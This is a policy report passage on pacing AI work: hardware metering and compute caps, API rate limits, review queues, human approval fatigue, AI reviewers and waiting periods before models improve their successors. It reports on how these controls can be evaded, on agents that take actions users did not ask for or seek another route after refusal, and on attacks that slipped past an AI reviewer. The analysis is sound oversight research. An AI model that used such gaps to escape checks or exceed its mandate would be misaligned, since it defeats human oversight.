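Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define what the caps count. An auditor would start from one output and trace back every computation that could have changed it, including running and training the model, preparing its data, and any work by other AI systems that fed into it. The tracing stops wherever a person made a significant change. The rate is the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them.

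Under this definition, a million unrelated chats are a million small systems, while 10,000 agents that read one another's messages are one large system. This seems right, since the worry about parallel copies is mostly about copies that work together. But the appendixes also suggest approximating the rate by the total speed of the computers running the model, which would add the unrelated chats together. The rule about human changes also leaves a gap, because a company could have an employee edit every intermediate result and argue that the count restarts each time. A regulator would have to decide how much editing is significant.

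### Enforcement inside the chips

Aguirre wants the hardware to enforce the limits, because anyone can copy or alter software, while only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Modern phones already refuse to run unapproved system software. Metering, the part of his plan closest to a throughput cap, would work in a similar way:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip signs its messages with the key, so nothing else can impersonate it.
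2. The chip reports its use to a "governor", by default the company that sold it, and asks permission for a fixed amount of further work, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens.
3. The governor sends back a signed licence, and the chip counts down the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

A licence could also require signatures from several governors, so that no single company or government controls it.

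Suppose a cluster of chips runs at 10^18 FLOP/s and each licence covers 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or ten minutes of computation. Withholding the next licence would stop the cluster within ten minutes. That is far slower than the 35 seconds OpenAI needs to halt its research models, and a cluster of that size could write nearly three billion tokens in the meantime. The advantage of metering is instead that the chips stop unless somebody allows them to continue. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's test continued for eight days because nobody decided to stop it. With metering, somebody would have had to approve it repeatedly, though renewing licences automatically would remove most of this benefit.

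Aguirre would also make each chip unable to connect to chips outside an approved list. This would limit how many chips can work as one cluster, which is effective against training because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. It would do much less against a team of agents. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations sent only about nine messages per second in total. An ordinary internet connection could carry that, so agents on separate clusters could still work together.

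He says least about the part closest to this report's subject, a speed limit that the governor would set on each model. The governor could do this by limiting which chips may connect, "or by more sophisticated means". He gives no figure in tokens per second.

The appendixes propose that the US government first ask companies to pause any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would require them to register large training runs, and clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a governor. Countries that make advanced chips would then set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chips would send reports directly to it. Software updates to existing chips could provide a first version, but a robust one would need new chips.

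### What 10^20 operations per second allows

For each token, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for every parameter it uses, and most large models now use only a small share of their parameters at a time. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, which takes roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The table shows how many streams of 50 tokens per second would fit under Aguirre's cap.

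| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per token | Streams at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for leading models of early 2024 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 2 to 20 million |
| GPT-5 | 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 | 3 to 20 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 10 million |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 × 10^10 | 25 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4.6 × 10^10 | 43 million |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* inferred the GPT-5 figures from a guess at the model's size. The last three are for open models, whose sizes are public.

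These figures leave out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as a conversation gets longer. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) therefore calculates a separate figure for each token based on its position in the conversation. The figures also count only operations that the chips carry out, and chips are often idle or waiting for memory. If regulators counted the hardware's full capacity, as the appendixes' approximation implies, the cap would be much tighter. By Epoch AI's figures, about 139 of the Nvidia racks described earlier reach 10^20 FLOP/s, counted in 4-bit operations. They could serve about 1.6 million conversations with Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, but only around 40,000 if each request came with 128,000 tokens of input.

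The precision of the arithmetic also matters. A chip can do roughly four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same rack would count for about a quarter as much against the cap if the rule counted 16-bit operations instead of 4-bit ones. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, uses 16-bit operations as the standard. A working rule would need to specify all of these choices, since together they can change its effect a thousandfold.

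A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow one system nearly as much computation as OpenAI used on inference for all its customers in autumn 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated that this much computation could do the work of about 7 million people, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, on tasks the models were able to do. Dividing the cap by the common estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a brain gives about 100,000 people.

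### What a human-speed cap would be

In 2024, Aguirre estimated how much computation an AI needs to process text at human speed. He multiplied 560 trillion FLOP per token, a figure from leaked information about GPT-4, by seven tokens per second and got 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The 560 trillion looks like a unit error for 560 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, which he used as a check, activates all of its 405 billion parameters and so needs only about 810 billion FLOP per token. Idle chips cannot explain a thousandfold gap, because Epoch AI assumes that chips do 5 to 30 per cent of their possible work, which accounts for a factor of 20 at most.

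A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 10,000 to 100,000 instances running at human speed using his figure, or about 26 million using the corrected one.

The next table starts from an amount of text and gives the cap that would allow it. It assumes a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 and counts only the tokens the model writes.

| What the cap would allow | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
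| One instance at silent reading speed | 5.3 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| As much as 1,000 people can read in eight-hour days | 1,770 | 3.7 × 10^14 |
| 10,000 agents at the average pace of the Navier–Stokes team | 410,000 | 8.5 × 10^16 |
| Aguirre's reporting threshold | 4.8 million | 10^18 |
| Aguirre's cap | 480 million | 10^20 |

Holding one instance to human reading speed would require a cap about 90 million times lower than Aguirre's. Reading everything a system could write at his cap would take about 270 million people working full time.

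The third row shows that the largest known team of agents would have used less than a thousandth of the cap and would not have reached the reporting threshold. OpenAI's model may need more computation per token than Kimi K3, and the agents also read a lot of text, but even a hundred times as much computation would have stayed under the cap. So a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would not have slowed the best-documented case of AI outpacing human researchers.

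A much lower cap would be hard to enforce. By Aguirre's conversion, one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 10^15 FLOP/s. Even allowing for idle time, a handful of H100s could generate as much text as 1,000 people can read. Inspectors can find a cluster of 10,000 of the newest chips, roughly the number needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, but they have little chance of finding every machine with eight chips.

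### The drawbacks Aguirre concedes

Aguirre accepts that his caps would solve only part of the problem of governing AI and would become harder to maintain. He cites a study that found that the cost of hardware for a given level of performance falls by about 30 per cent a year. A fixed limit would therefore apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single consumer chips.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit by reducing the computation a system needs. The same study found that the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the strongest AI systems, a system that needed the full 10^20 FLOP/s when Aguirre proposed the cap in February 2025 would need only about 2 × 10^19 by late 2026. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate, but he concedes that computation might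 eventually become irrelevant and that regulators would then have to judge risks or capabilities directly.

He also expects objections over privacy and surveillance. He answers that the oversight needs only measurements of how much the chips compute, with no access to data or models, and that the software could be open to inspection. That answer works for a limit on whole clusters, but enforcing a rule based on his own definition would require looking at agents' messages to find out which agents had influenced which outputs.

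### How existing rate limits work

AI companies already cap their customers' use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Anthropic enforces them with a token bucket algorithm, which is older than language models and uses "tokens" to mean units of permission that need not be pieces of text.

The bucket has a maximum capacity and fills at a constant rate. Each unit a customer uses takes one unit out. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses further requests with an error message, which usually says how long to wait. When the customer uses less than the refill rate, the bucket fills up again, and once it is full any further refill is lost. The most a customer can use in a period is therefore

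use ≤ capacity + refill rate × time

On Anthropic's highest standard tier, the limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 800,000 output tokens per minute, which refills at about 13,300 per second. If unused allowance can build up for at most one minute, a customer who had been idle could use 800,000 tokens in a burst and then about 13,300 per second indefinitely. Anthropic may enforce the limit over shorter intervals, which would make the burst smaller.

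This is a loose throughput cap that doesn't slow any single instance. It allows roughly 200 instances to write at once at Fable's usual speed. Running for a full day, they would write 1.15 billion tokens, enough to keep about 7,500 people reading full time.

The limits apply to a whole organisation, so creating more API keys or projects within it does not raise them. But most models have separate limits. A customer on the top tier who used every listed model at once could produce 17.6 million output tokens per minute, 22 times the limit for Fable 5.2 alone. Fast mode and the service for large overnight jobs have additional limits of their own. Input limits are looser still, because most input that the server has recently stored does not count towards them. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million if the server already holds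 80 per cent of them.

Two other limits may matter more. One is a spending cap of $200,000 per month on the top tier. At $50 per million tokens, the price behind Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, that buys four billion tokens, or about three and a half days of Fable 5.2 at full rate. The other is a "ramp limit", which lets customers exceed their recent peak use by only a fixed step each minute, up to the ordinary limit. Anthropic doesn't describe this as a defence against runaway agents, but it would slow down a swarm that kept starting copies of itself.

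Anthropic sets these limits to prevent abuse and share capacity among customers, and larger customers can negotiate higher ones. The limits also apply only to customers. OpenAI's agents in July and September 2026 ran inside the company, where such limits would apply only if the company imposed them on itself.

### What rate limits can and cannot do

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assessed 20 ways to govern inference, judging how ready each was from the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen already exist as commercial products in some form, including rate limits, token counts, customer identification and account suspension. A government could change the numbers in existing quotas without building anything new.

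Ansari then assessed each method against 12 kinds of adversary, which he got by combining three levels of resources with four roles (the developer of a model, the company that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it). Rate limits were adequate against two and partly effective against four, and the other six were outside their scope. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a state that runs its own AI, and 17 failed.

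He considers rate limits partly effective even there, arguing that a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This seems generous, since a government with its own data centres would set its own quotas. The ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than test results. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the methods and gave the same rating for five.

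### What to count and who could check

A regulator can count tokens, operations or chips. Tokens are the easiest for providers to count, because every large provider already records them for billing, including hidden reasoning tokens. But a token from a small model may take a twentieth of the computation of a token from a large one. Counting operations accounts for model size, but it requires details that companies keep secret. Chips are the easiest for an outsider to count, but counting them gives the least information about what they are doing.

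Only the provider routinely sees all three, and it has a commercial reason to understate them. A cloud company that rents out chips can check how many a customer uses. Aguirre would go further and eventually have each output carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. According to Ansari's review, some chips can already certify which program they are running, but none of the four companies offers such certificates with its models' answers. He estimates that they could do so in two to three years. Mathematically proving that a given model produced a given answer still takes far too much computation for a leading model, and he thinks it needs perhaps five to ten years of research.

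Inspectors inside the companies could start sooner. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks auditors with the same access as employees would be enough within one country if backed by legal penalties and whistleblower protection. Between rival states, it would want devices attached to the data centres' networks, though these would miss computers that a country had hidden.

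The simplest way around a throughput cap is to split use. If each organisation may use 800,000 tokens per minute, one person can register ten companies and use 8 million. Providers can hinder this by checking identities, but it is much harder to stop a customer from using several providers, because each sees only its own share and has no reason to report it to the others. Capping a customer's total use would require a customer register shared across providers, for which the usual model is banks' rules on identifying customers. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting.

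Anyone with enough hardware can also bypass providers by downloading a model like Kimi K3 and running it with no rate limit, and several networks divide a model's work among volunteers' computers in different countries. Ansari concludes that controls on the chips themselves are the only fallback in these cases. Aguirre's plan takes this approach, but it is difficult to apply to small numbers of chips.

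### Capping the computation spent on AI research

A cap can also apply to one use of AI. The greatest concern is AI that speeds up the development of better AI, and the companies that do this work are few and large, so dividing it among hundreds of accounts would gain them little. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their models, for example because the law requires them to spend all their computation on serving customers.
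- Companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computation on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- Companies may use only older models, for example ones that finished training at least nine months earlier, for AI research. This resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposes.
- Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which has to stay below a limit such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

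The second option is a throughput cap on research. It would not reduce the total amount of AI thinking, and may increase it, because the computation would move from research to serving customers. Companies would keep their revenue, so this cap would be easier to accept than one on all AI thinking.

It is hard to decide which research should count towards the safety share, since a lot of research both improves safety and makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would avoid that judgement by requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used the share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But a company may not want to run safety experiments on its best models if publishing them reveals how those models work. The group therefore suggests starting the share at 5 per cent, letting auditors approve exceptions,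 and raising the share once the arrangement works.

Companies could also get around the 70 per cent rule by selling computation to an outside firm that makes training data and sells it back, or by training on their customers' conversations. The proposal bans both. It cannot stop engineers from finding ways to run models more efficiently, so researchers would get more out of the remaining computation each year.

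Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress give an idea of the effect. If a company's research computation falls to a tenth, progress slows about 6 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Straight after the cut, progress slows tenfold because the company can train only a tenth as fast. Research into better algorithms slows by less, and each improvement makes the remaining computation go further, so part of the speed returns. For a cut by a factor of k, the slowdown settles at

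slowdown = k^((α + β) / (1 + β))

Here α measures how strongly research effort depends on computation, and β how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is very large, algorithms hardly improve and the slowdown is the full factor k. If β is zero, the slowdown is only k^α. For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 1.25, a tenfold cut produces a sixfold slowdown.

The second option would probably cut research computation by less than tenfold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about 44 per cent of its computation on inference, which leaves 56 per cent for training and experiments. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the computation would, so the effective share falls from 56 per cent to 10 per cent, a factor of 5.6. With the same α and β, progress would slow by a factor of about 3.8. In the group's example,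 AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating programming to outperforming the best experts at nearly everything. At the slower pace, this would take almost six years if every competing developer faced the same limit.

These figures depend heavily on α, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The model also leaves out the resources needed to start a training run from scratch, so the real slowdown could be somewhat larger. A tenfold cut made two years before AI can fully automate programming produces a smaller slowdown, about fivefold.

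The AI Futures Project's main criticism of its own second option is that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models could help with safety research. It therefore prefers the fourth option in principle, but that option depends on assessors, whom companies would try to influence and a government could turn against a company it disliked. Computation shares are much harder to abuse in this way because an auditor can check them against records.

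## Pacing AI work to what people can review

A company could stay within any limit on computation and still produce far more work than its staff can check. Under review pacing, the people who check the work set the pace instead.

### Where the person comes in

The strictest form of pacing is an approval gate, where the agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending a payment, and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes how to build a gate that the agent cannot skip, by putting a separate layer of software between the agent and its tools. This layer lets each request through, blocks it, edits it (for example by removing confidential data) or holds it for a person. When it holds a request, it shows the reviewer the proposed action and its context, records the decision and resumes the work accordingly. A review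 can start because a developer's rule requires it, the agent asks for help, or the software coordinating the agents detects something odd, such as mounting costs.

Gates use up reviewers' attention quickly. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype, a simulated supply-chain application used its tools about 32 times per run and stopped for review about nine times. At two minutes per review, each run would take 19 minutes of a reviewer's time, so a full-time reviewer could keep up with about 26 runs a day. A script approved every request in these tests, so they show that the pausing works but not how well people would judge the requests.

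A reviewer who turns down an agent's request may then face much the same step in a different form. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, agents are designed to look for another route when a person refuses one.

A checkpoint comes after a whole batch of work. The car-automation company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in the morning. This interrupts people much less often than a gate, but it is only safe if the agent works on an isolated copy until someone approves the result. The agent can start its next batch while the last one awaits review, but if the new batch builds on the old one, a rejection can ruin both. Suppose reviewers reject one batch in ten and an agent works five batches ahead, each building on the one before. There is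 a 41 per cent chance that they reject at least one of the five, which can ruin any batches after it.

A production limit caps how much work the agents may submit in the first place, based on how much the reviewers can handle.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | Who decides when to review | What happens during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | One action | The developer's rules, the agent or the coordinating software | The agent stops at that step |
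| Checkpoint | A finished batch | The operator, by choosing the size of a batch | The batch has no effect, but the agent may start another |
| Production limit | Each item, at a rate reviewers can manage | Whoever measures the reviewers' capacity | Agents do not start new items |

Unlike a 14-day waiting period, which ends on schedule, a review queue releases work only when someone has checked it.

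### A queue with one reviewer

If one reviewer handles an average of 20 items a day, letting the agents submit 20 a day fails badly.

In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random moments, each takes a random time to review, and one person deals with them in order. The average delay, including the review itself, is then

average delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in items per day. At 18 arrivals a day, the delay is 1/(20 − 18), or half a day. At 19.8 it is 1/0.2, or five days. A 10 per cent increase in work has made the delay ten times as long.

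| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity used | Average delay (working days) | Average number of items in the queue or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 | 99 |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When 20 items arrive a day, the reviewer has just enough capacity to keep up on average, but the queue has no stable length because the reviewer can't save idle time for later. On a slow morning the queue empties and the reviewer sits idle, while on a busy one items pile up. A backlog clears only as fast as capacity exceeds arrivals. If the reviewer is off sick for a day, recovery takes nine working days at 18 arrivals a day and 99 at 19.8.

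A cap therefore has to sit well below reviewers' capacity, and how far below depends on the delay the operator can accept. When people check the work only after it has taken effect, time in the queue delays their response to any harm. An agent doing something harmful then carries on for five days instead of half a day before anyone opens the file.

Reviews are finished sooner if reviewers share a queue. If 36 items arrive each day and two people can each review 20 a day, the average delay is about a quarter of a day with a shared queue, and about half a day if each person has a separate queue that receives 18 items a day.

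An operator can also cap the amount of unreviewed work instead of the rate at which it arrives. Suppose the agents may have ten items outstanding and can submit another only when the reviewer finishes one. If there is always work waiting, the reviewer completes 20 items a day, and each item is finished half a day after it is submitted. That is two more items per day than under the rate cap, with the same delay. The agents spend more time idle, which matters little, but the reviewer never has a free moment, which may be a problem.

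Evidence indicates that reviewers under pressure speed up by looking less carefully, but the formula assumes they keep the same pace and standard.

### What happens to review under load

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all such requests.

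A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent among those who saw it early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

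The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the requests with its own feature. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, since testers had equally little at stake early and late in a session.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new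 users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users gave it more freedom but did not step in much more often.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign that the user trusts the agent and no longer needs to be asked, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

People without a software background do somewhat better when there are few requests, but not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually let through about 40 per cent of the seven. Another group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.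 They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but let through about 60 per cent of the excessive actions. The rules themselves caused few of these failures. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Human review works better for larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting a job, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. A plan comes up once, when the user has to think about the job anyway.

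Reviewing finished code also takes longer when there is more of it. Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams' data, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more pull requests than teams with little, but had 91 per cent longer review times and 9 per cent more bugs per developer. Later that year CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI help. Both companies profit from concern about code quality, and neither comparison was a controlled experiment. AI models have also become much better at programming by late 2026. Still, a team that doubles its output without adding reviewers moves down the table above, whether people or AI write the code.

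### Can people be asked too often?

Asking reviewers about more actions could make a system less safe if their attention wears out. Turan (2026) tried to quantify this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, with some figures measured and others taken from a simulation.

Turan collected 125 actions that a programming agent might take, with an emphasis on hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a rule-bound reviewer, then labelled the same actions. Their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This makes it plausible that people would disagree about risk too, but it doesn't measure how much.

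Turan also tested a filter that scores each action's risk, then either allows the action or sends it to a person. To catch every dangerous action, the filter had to send nearly every action to a person, including almost all the safe ones. This measurement depends on one person's labels.

The decline in safety comes from a simulation. Turan assumed that a reviewer catches everything up to some number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20 per cent. Under those assumptions, the safest filter sends only some of the actions to people.

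| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent to a person at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if a person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and does not describe real people. The curve is also generous to reviewers, since a fresh one makes no mistakes under it, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

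Turan's conclusion rests on an invented curve, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check with real people. Suppose reviewers catch 17 per cent of dangerous actions when they get few requests and 5 per cent when they get many. Showing them a filtered short list then works better than showing them everything, as long as the list contains more than about 30 per cent of the dangerous actions (5 divided by 17). Even a mediocre filter should manage that, so Turan's conclusion probably holds. But reviewers would still miss most dangerous actions either way, and getting them to catch more than 17 per cent would help more.

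### Slowing agents when the reviewers fall behind

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) turn these findings into a rule in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Under the rule, an organisation would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer by risk level and time period. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow the agents, pause those doing low-priority work, or bring in more reviewers.

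If agents produce 24 items a day and their reviewer can handle 20, the backlog grows by four a day. Slowing every agent by a quarter cuts arrivals to 18 a day and the eventual delay to half a day. Pausing the agents that produce the six least important items does the same. Hiring a second reviewer cuts the delay to under a tenth of a day and keeps all 24 items. Slowing every agent is in effect a speed cap that applies only when people can't keep up, so it doesn't slow work the rest of the time.

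Queue length is a poor trigger on its own, because reviewers who approve everything without reading it will have a very short queue. Reid and colleagues would therefore also track how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. Planted errors are the best of these measures because the organisation knows the right answer, but they take up review capacity. One planted item a day raises arrivals from 18 to 19 and doubles the average delay to a full day. At that rate, a month would yield about 20 results, enough to detect a reviewer who has stopped reading but not one who has become slightly less careful.

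Two of their other recommendations matter for pacing. Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and undo its actions, since a reviewer who can only approve has little control. Organisations should also keep some decisions for people to make unaided, because reviewers who only check an AI's work gradually lose the skill to check it.

Reid and colleagues leave the maximum to each organisation. That is reasonable, because a payment and marketing text need different amounts of care, but it means the people who want more output may be the ones who set it. An organisation that adopts this rule should have someone other than the head of production set the maximum before a backlog appears.

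### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv already limits submissions to protect its human reviewers. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers there, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check each one. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced on arXiv's behalf that, from 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers a month. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every four or five papers. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. AI has removed that limit, and the two-paper rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who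 use AI.

The rules resemble the designs described above. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, notes that it also allows only three active submissions at a time, so it caps stock as well as flow. Rejected papers count towards the limit of two, which gives authors a reason to check their work before using up a moderator's time. An operator could give agents the same reason by counting rejected items against their quota.

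Submissions rose despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 in October, 4 per cent more than in September. The average monthly increase over the previous two years was just under 3 per cent. There is no sign of a slowdown, though one month is too short to judge and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

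The limit was never likely to cap total submissions, because it applies to each person and not to the site. At two papers each, 21,000 people can submit 42,000 papers, and most researchers never came close to two a month. It also counts only against the person who submits, so large collaborations can get round it by having different co-authors take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. An AI company that limited each agent's output but not the number of agents would have the same problem. To protect reviewers, the limit has to apply to everything that reaches them. That is much harder to impose on a website open to the world than on a company's own agents.

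Avasthi's main complaint is that human bandwidth now sets how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much science people are doing. With AI tools, a researcher can get from a question to a result in days instead of months, while still choosing the questions and judging the answers. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any review pacing, since holding output to what people can check means giving up the rest. arXiv's flat quota gives up more good work than it needs to, because it treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone who has generated three bad ones. A system that gave more room to people or agents whose past work had held up under review would waste less, though it would need an honest record of past reviews.

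### Letting AI do the reviewing

The obvious objection is that AI could do the checking instead of people. If AI can review work as fast as AI produces it, the queue disappears and there is no reason to slow the work down.

Anthropic's August study provides the best evidence for this. Its "auto mode" sends each risky command to a second AI system, which blocks dangerous ones and leaves the agent to find another way. Of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the AI check blocked 937, or 89 per cent, and the testers blocked 143. The AI check did as well late in a session as early on. It caught 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed only six that they caught, so having these testers review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

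Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

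The AI check performs less well against other kinds of mistake. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger, such as a deletion, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A stronger model may be better at recognising consent, but if the user never expressed a view, only the user can supply one. In one group in Yan's study, an AI reviewer replaced the human one and blocked roughly 54 per cent of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than the 60 per cent that people blocked when asked about each action.

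Reid and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer can make the same errors as the AI it reviews, and that agents trained on a reviewer's scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Anthropic reduces part of this risk by showing its AI reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. The evaluation group Apollo Research still found attacks that the reviewer missed. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against some of them, it missed 7 per cent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12.

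Those miss rates are far lower than a tired person's, but a constant miss rate lets through more harm as agents do more. If agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a month and the check stops 89 per cent, 11 succeed. With ten times as many agents, 110 succeed. Limiting the amount of work holds that number down. A better checker can do the same only if its miss rate falls as fast as the volume grows.

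Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and still recommends that people check changes to critical systems themselves. The testers in its study were not careful. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but little evidence about what a rested engineer would catch when reviewing one important change a day.

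AI review therefore raises the limit on how much work people can oversee, but doesn't remove that limit. Suppose an AI check settles nine items in ten and passes the rest to the reviewer who handles 20 a day. The agents can then produce 180 items a day instead of 18, and the delay for items that need a person is still half a day. If the agents produce 198 a day, the delay is five days again.

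## Waiting periods before a new model works on its successor

Review is hardest to keep up when the work under review is building models that work faster. Engineers at AI companies use their current model to write training code, filter data and run experiments for the next one. If the next model is better at those jobs, the one after it arrives sooner. This process, called recursive self-improvement, comes in degrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes both ends of the range. At one end, models give companies routine help, as they have for years, such as making the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it dangerous for any company to attempt. No AI can do it yet, but he expects one may be able to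 soon. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, places the industry in between, with AI doing most of the work and people supervising.

A waiting period delays the point at which the gains from one round of work start to speed up the next, without limiting how fast any model thinks. A new model can answer customers at full speed from its first day, while the old model continues its research at full speed. Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb neutrons, so each round of fission triggers less fission in the next.

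### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing progress on the most capable AI models. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. His sequel of 30 November turned these steps into five principles for legislation, the fourth of which is a speed limit.

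Under that principle, companies would have to wait a fixed time before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Parekh adds that safety and security staff may still use the model, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, and that he considers even a short one enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

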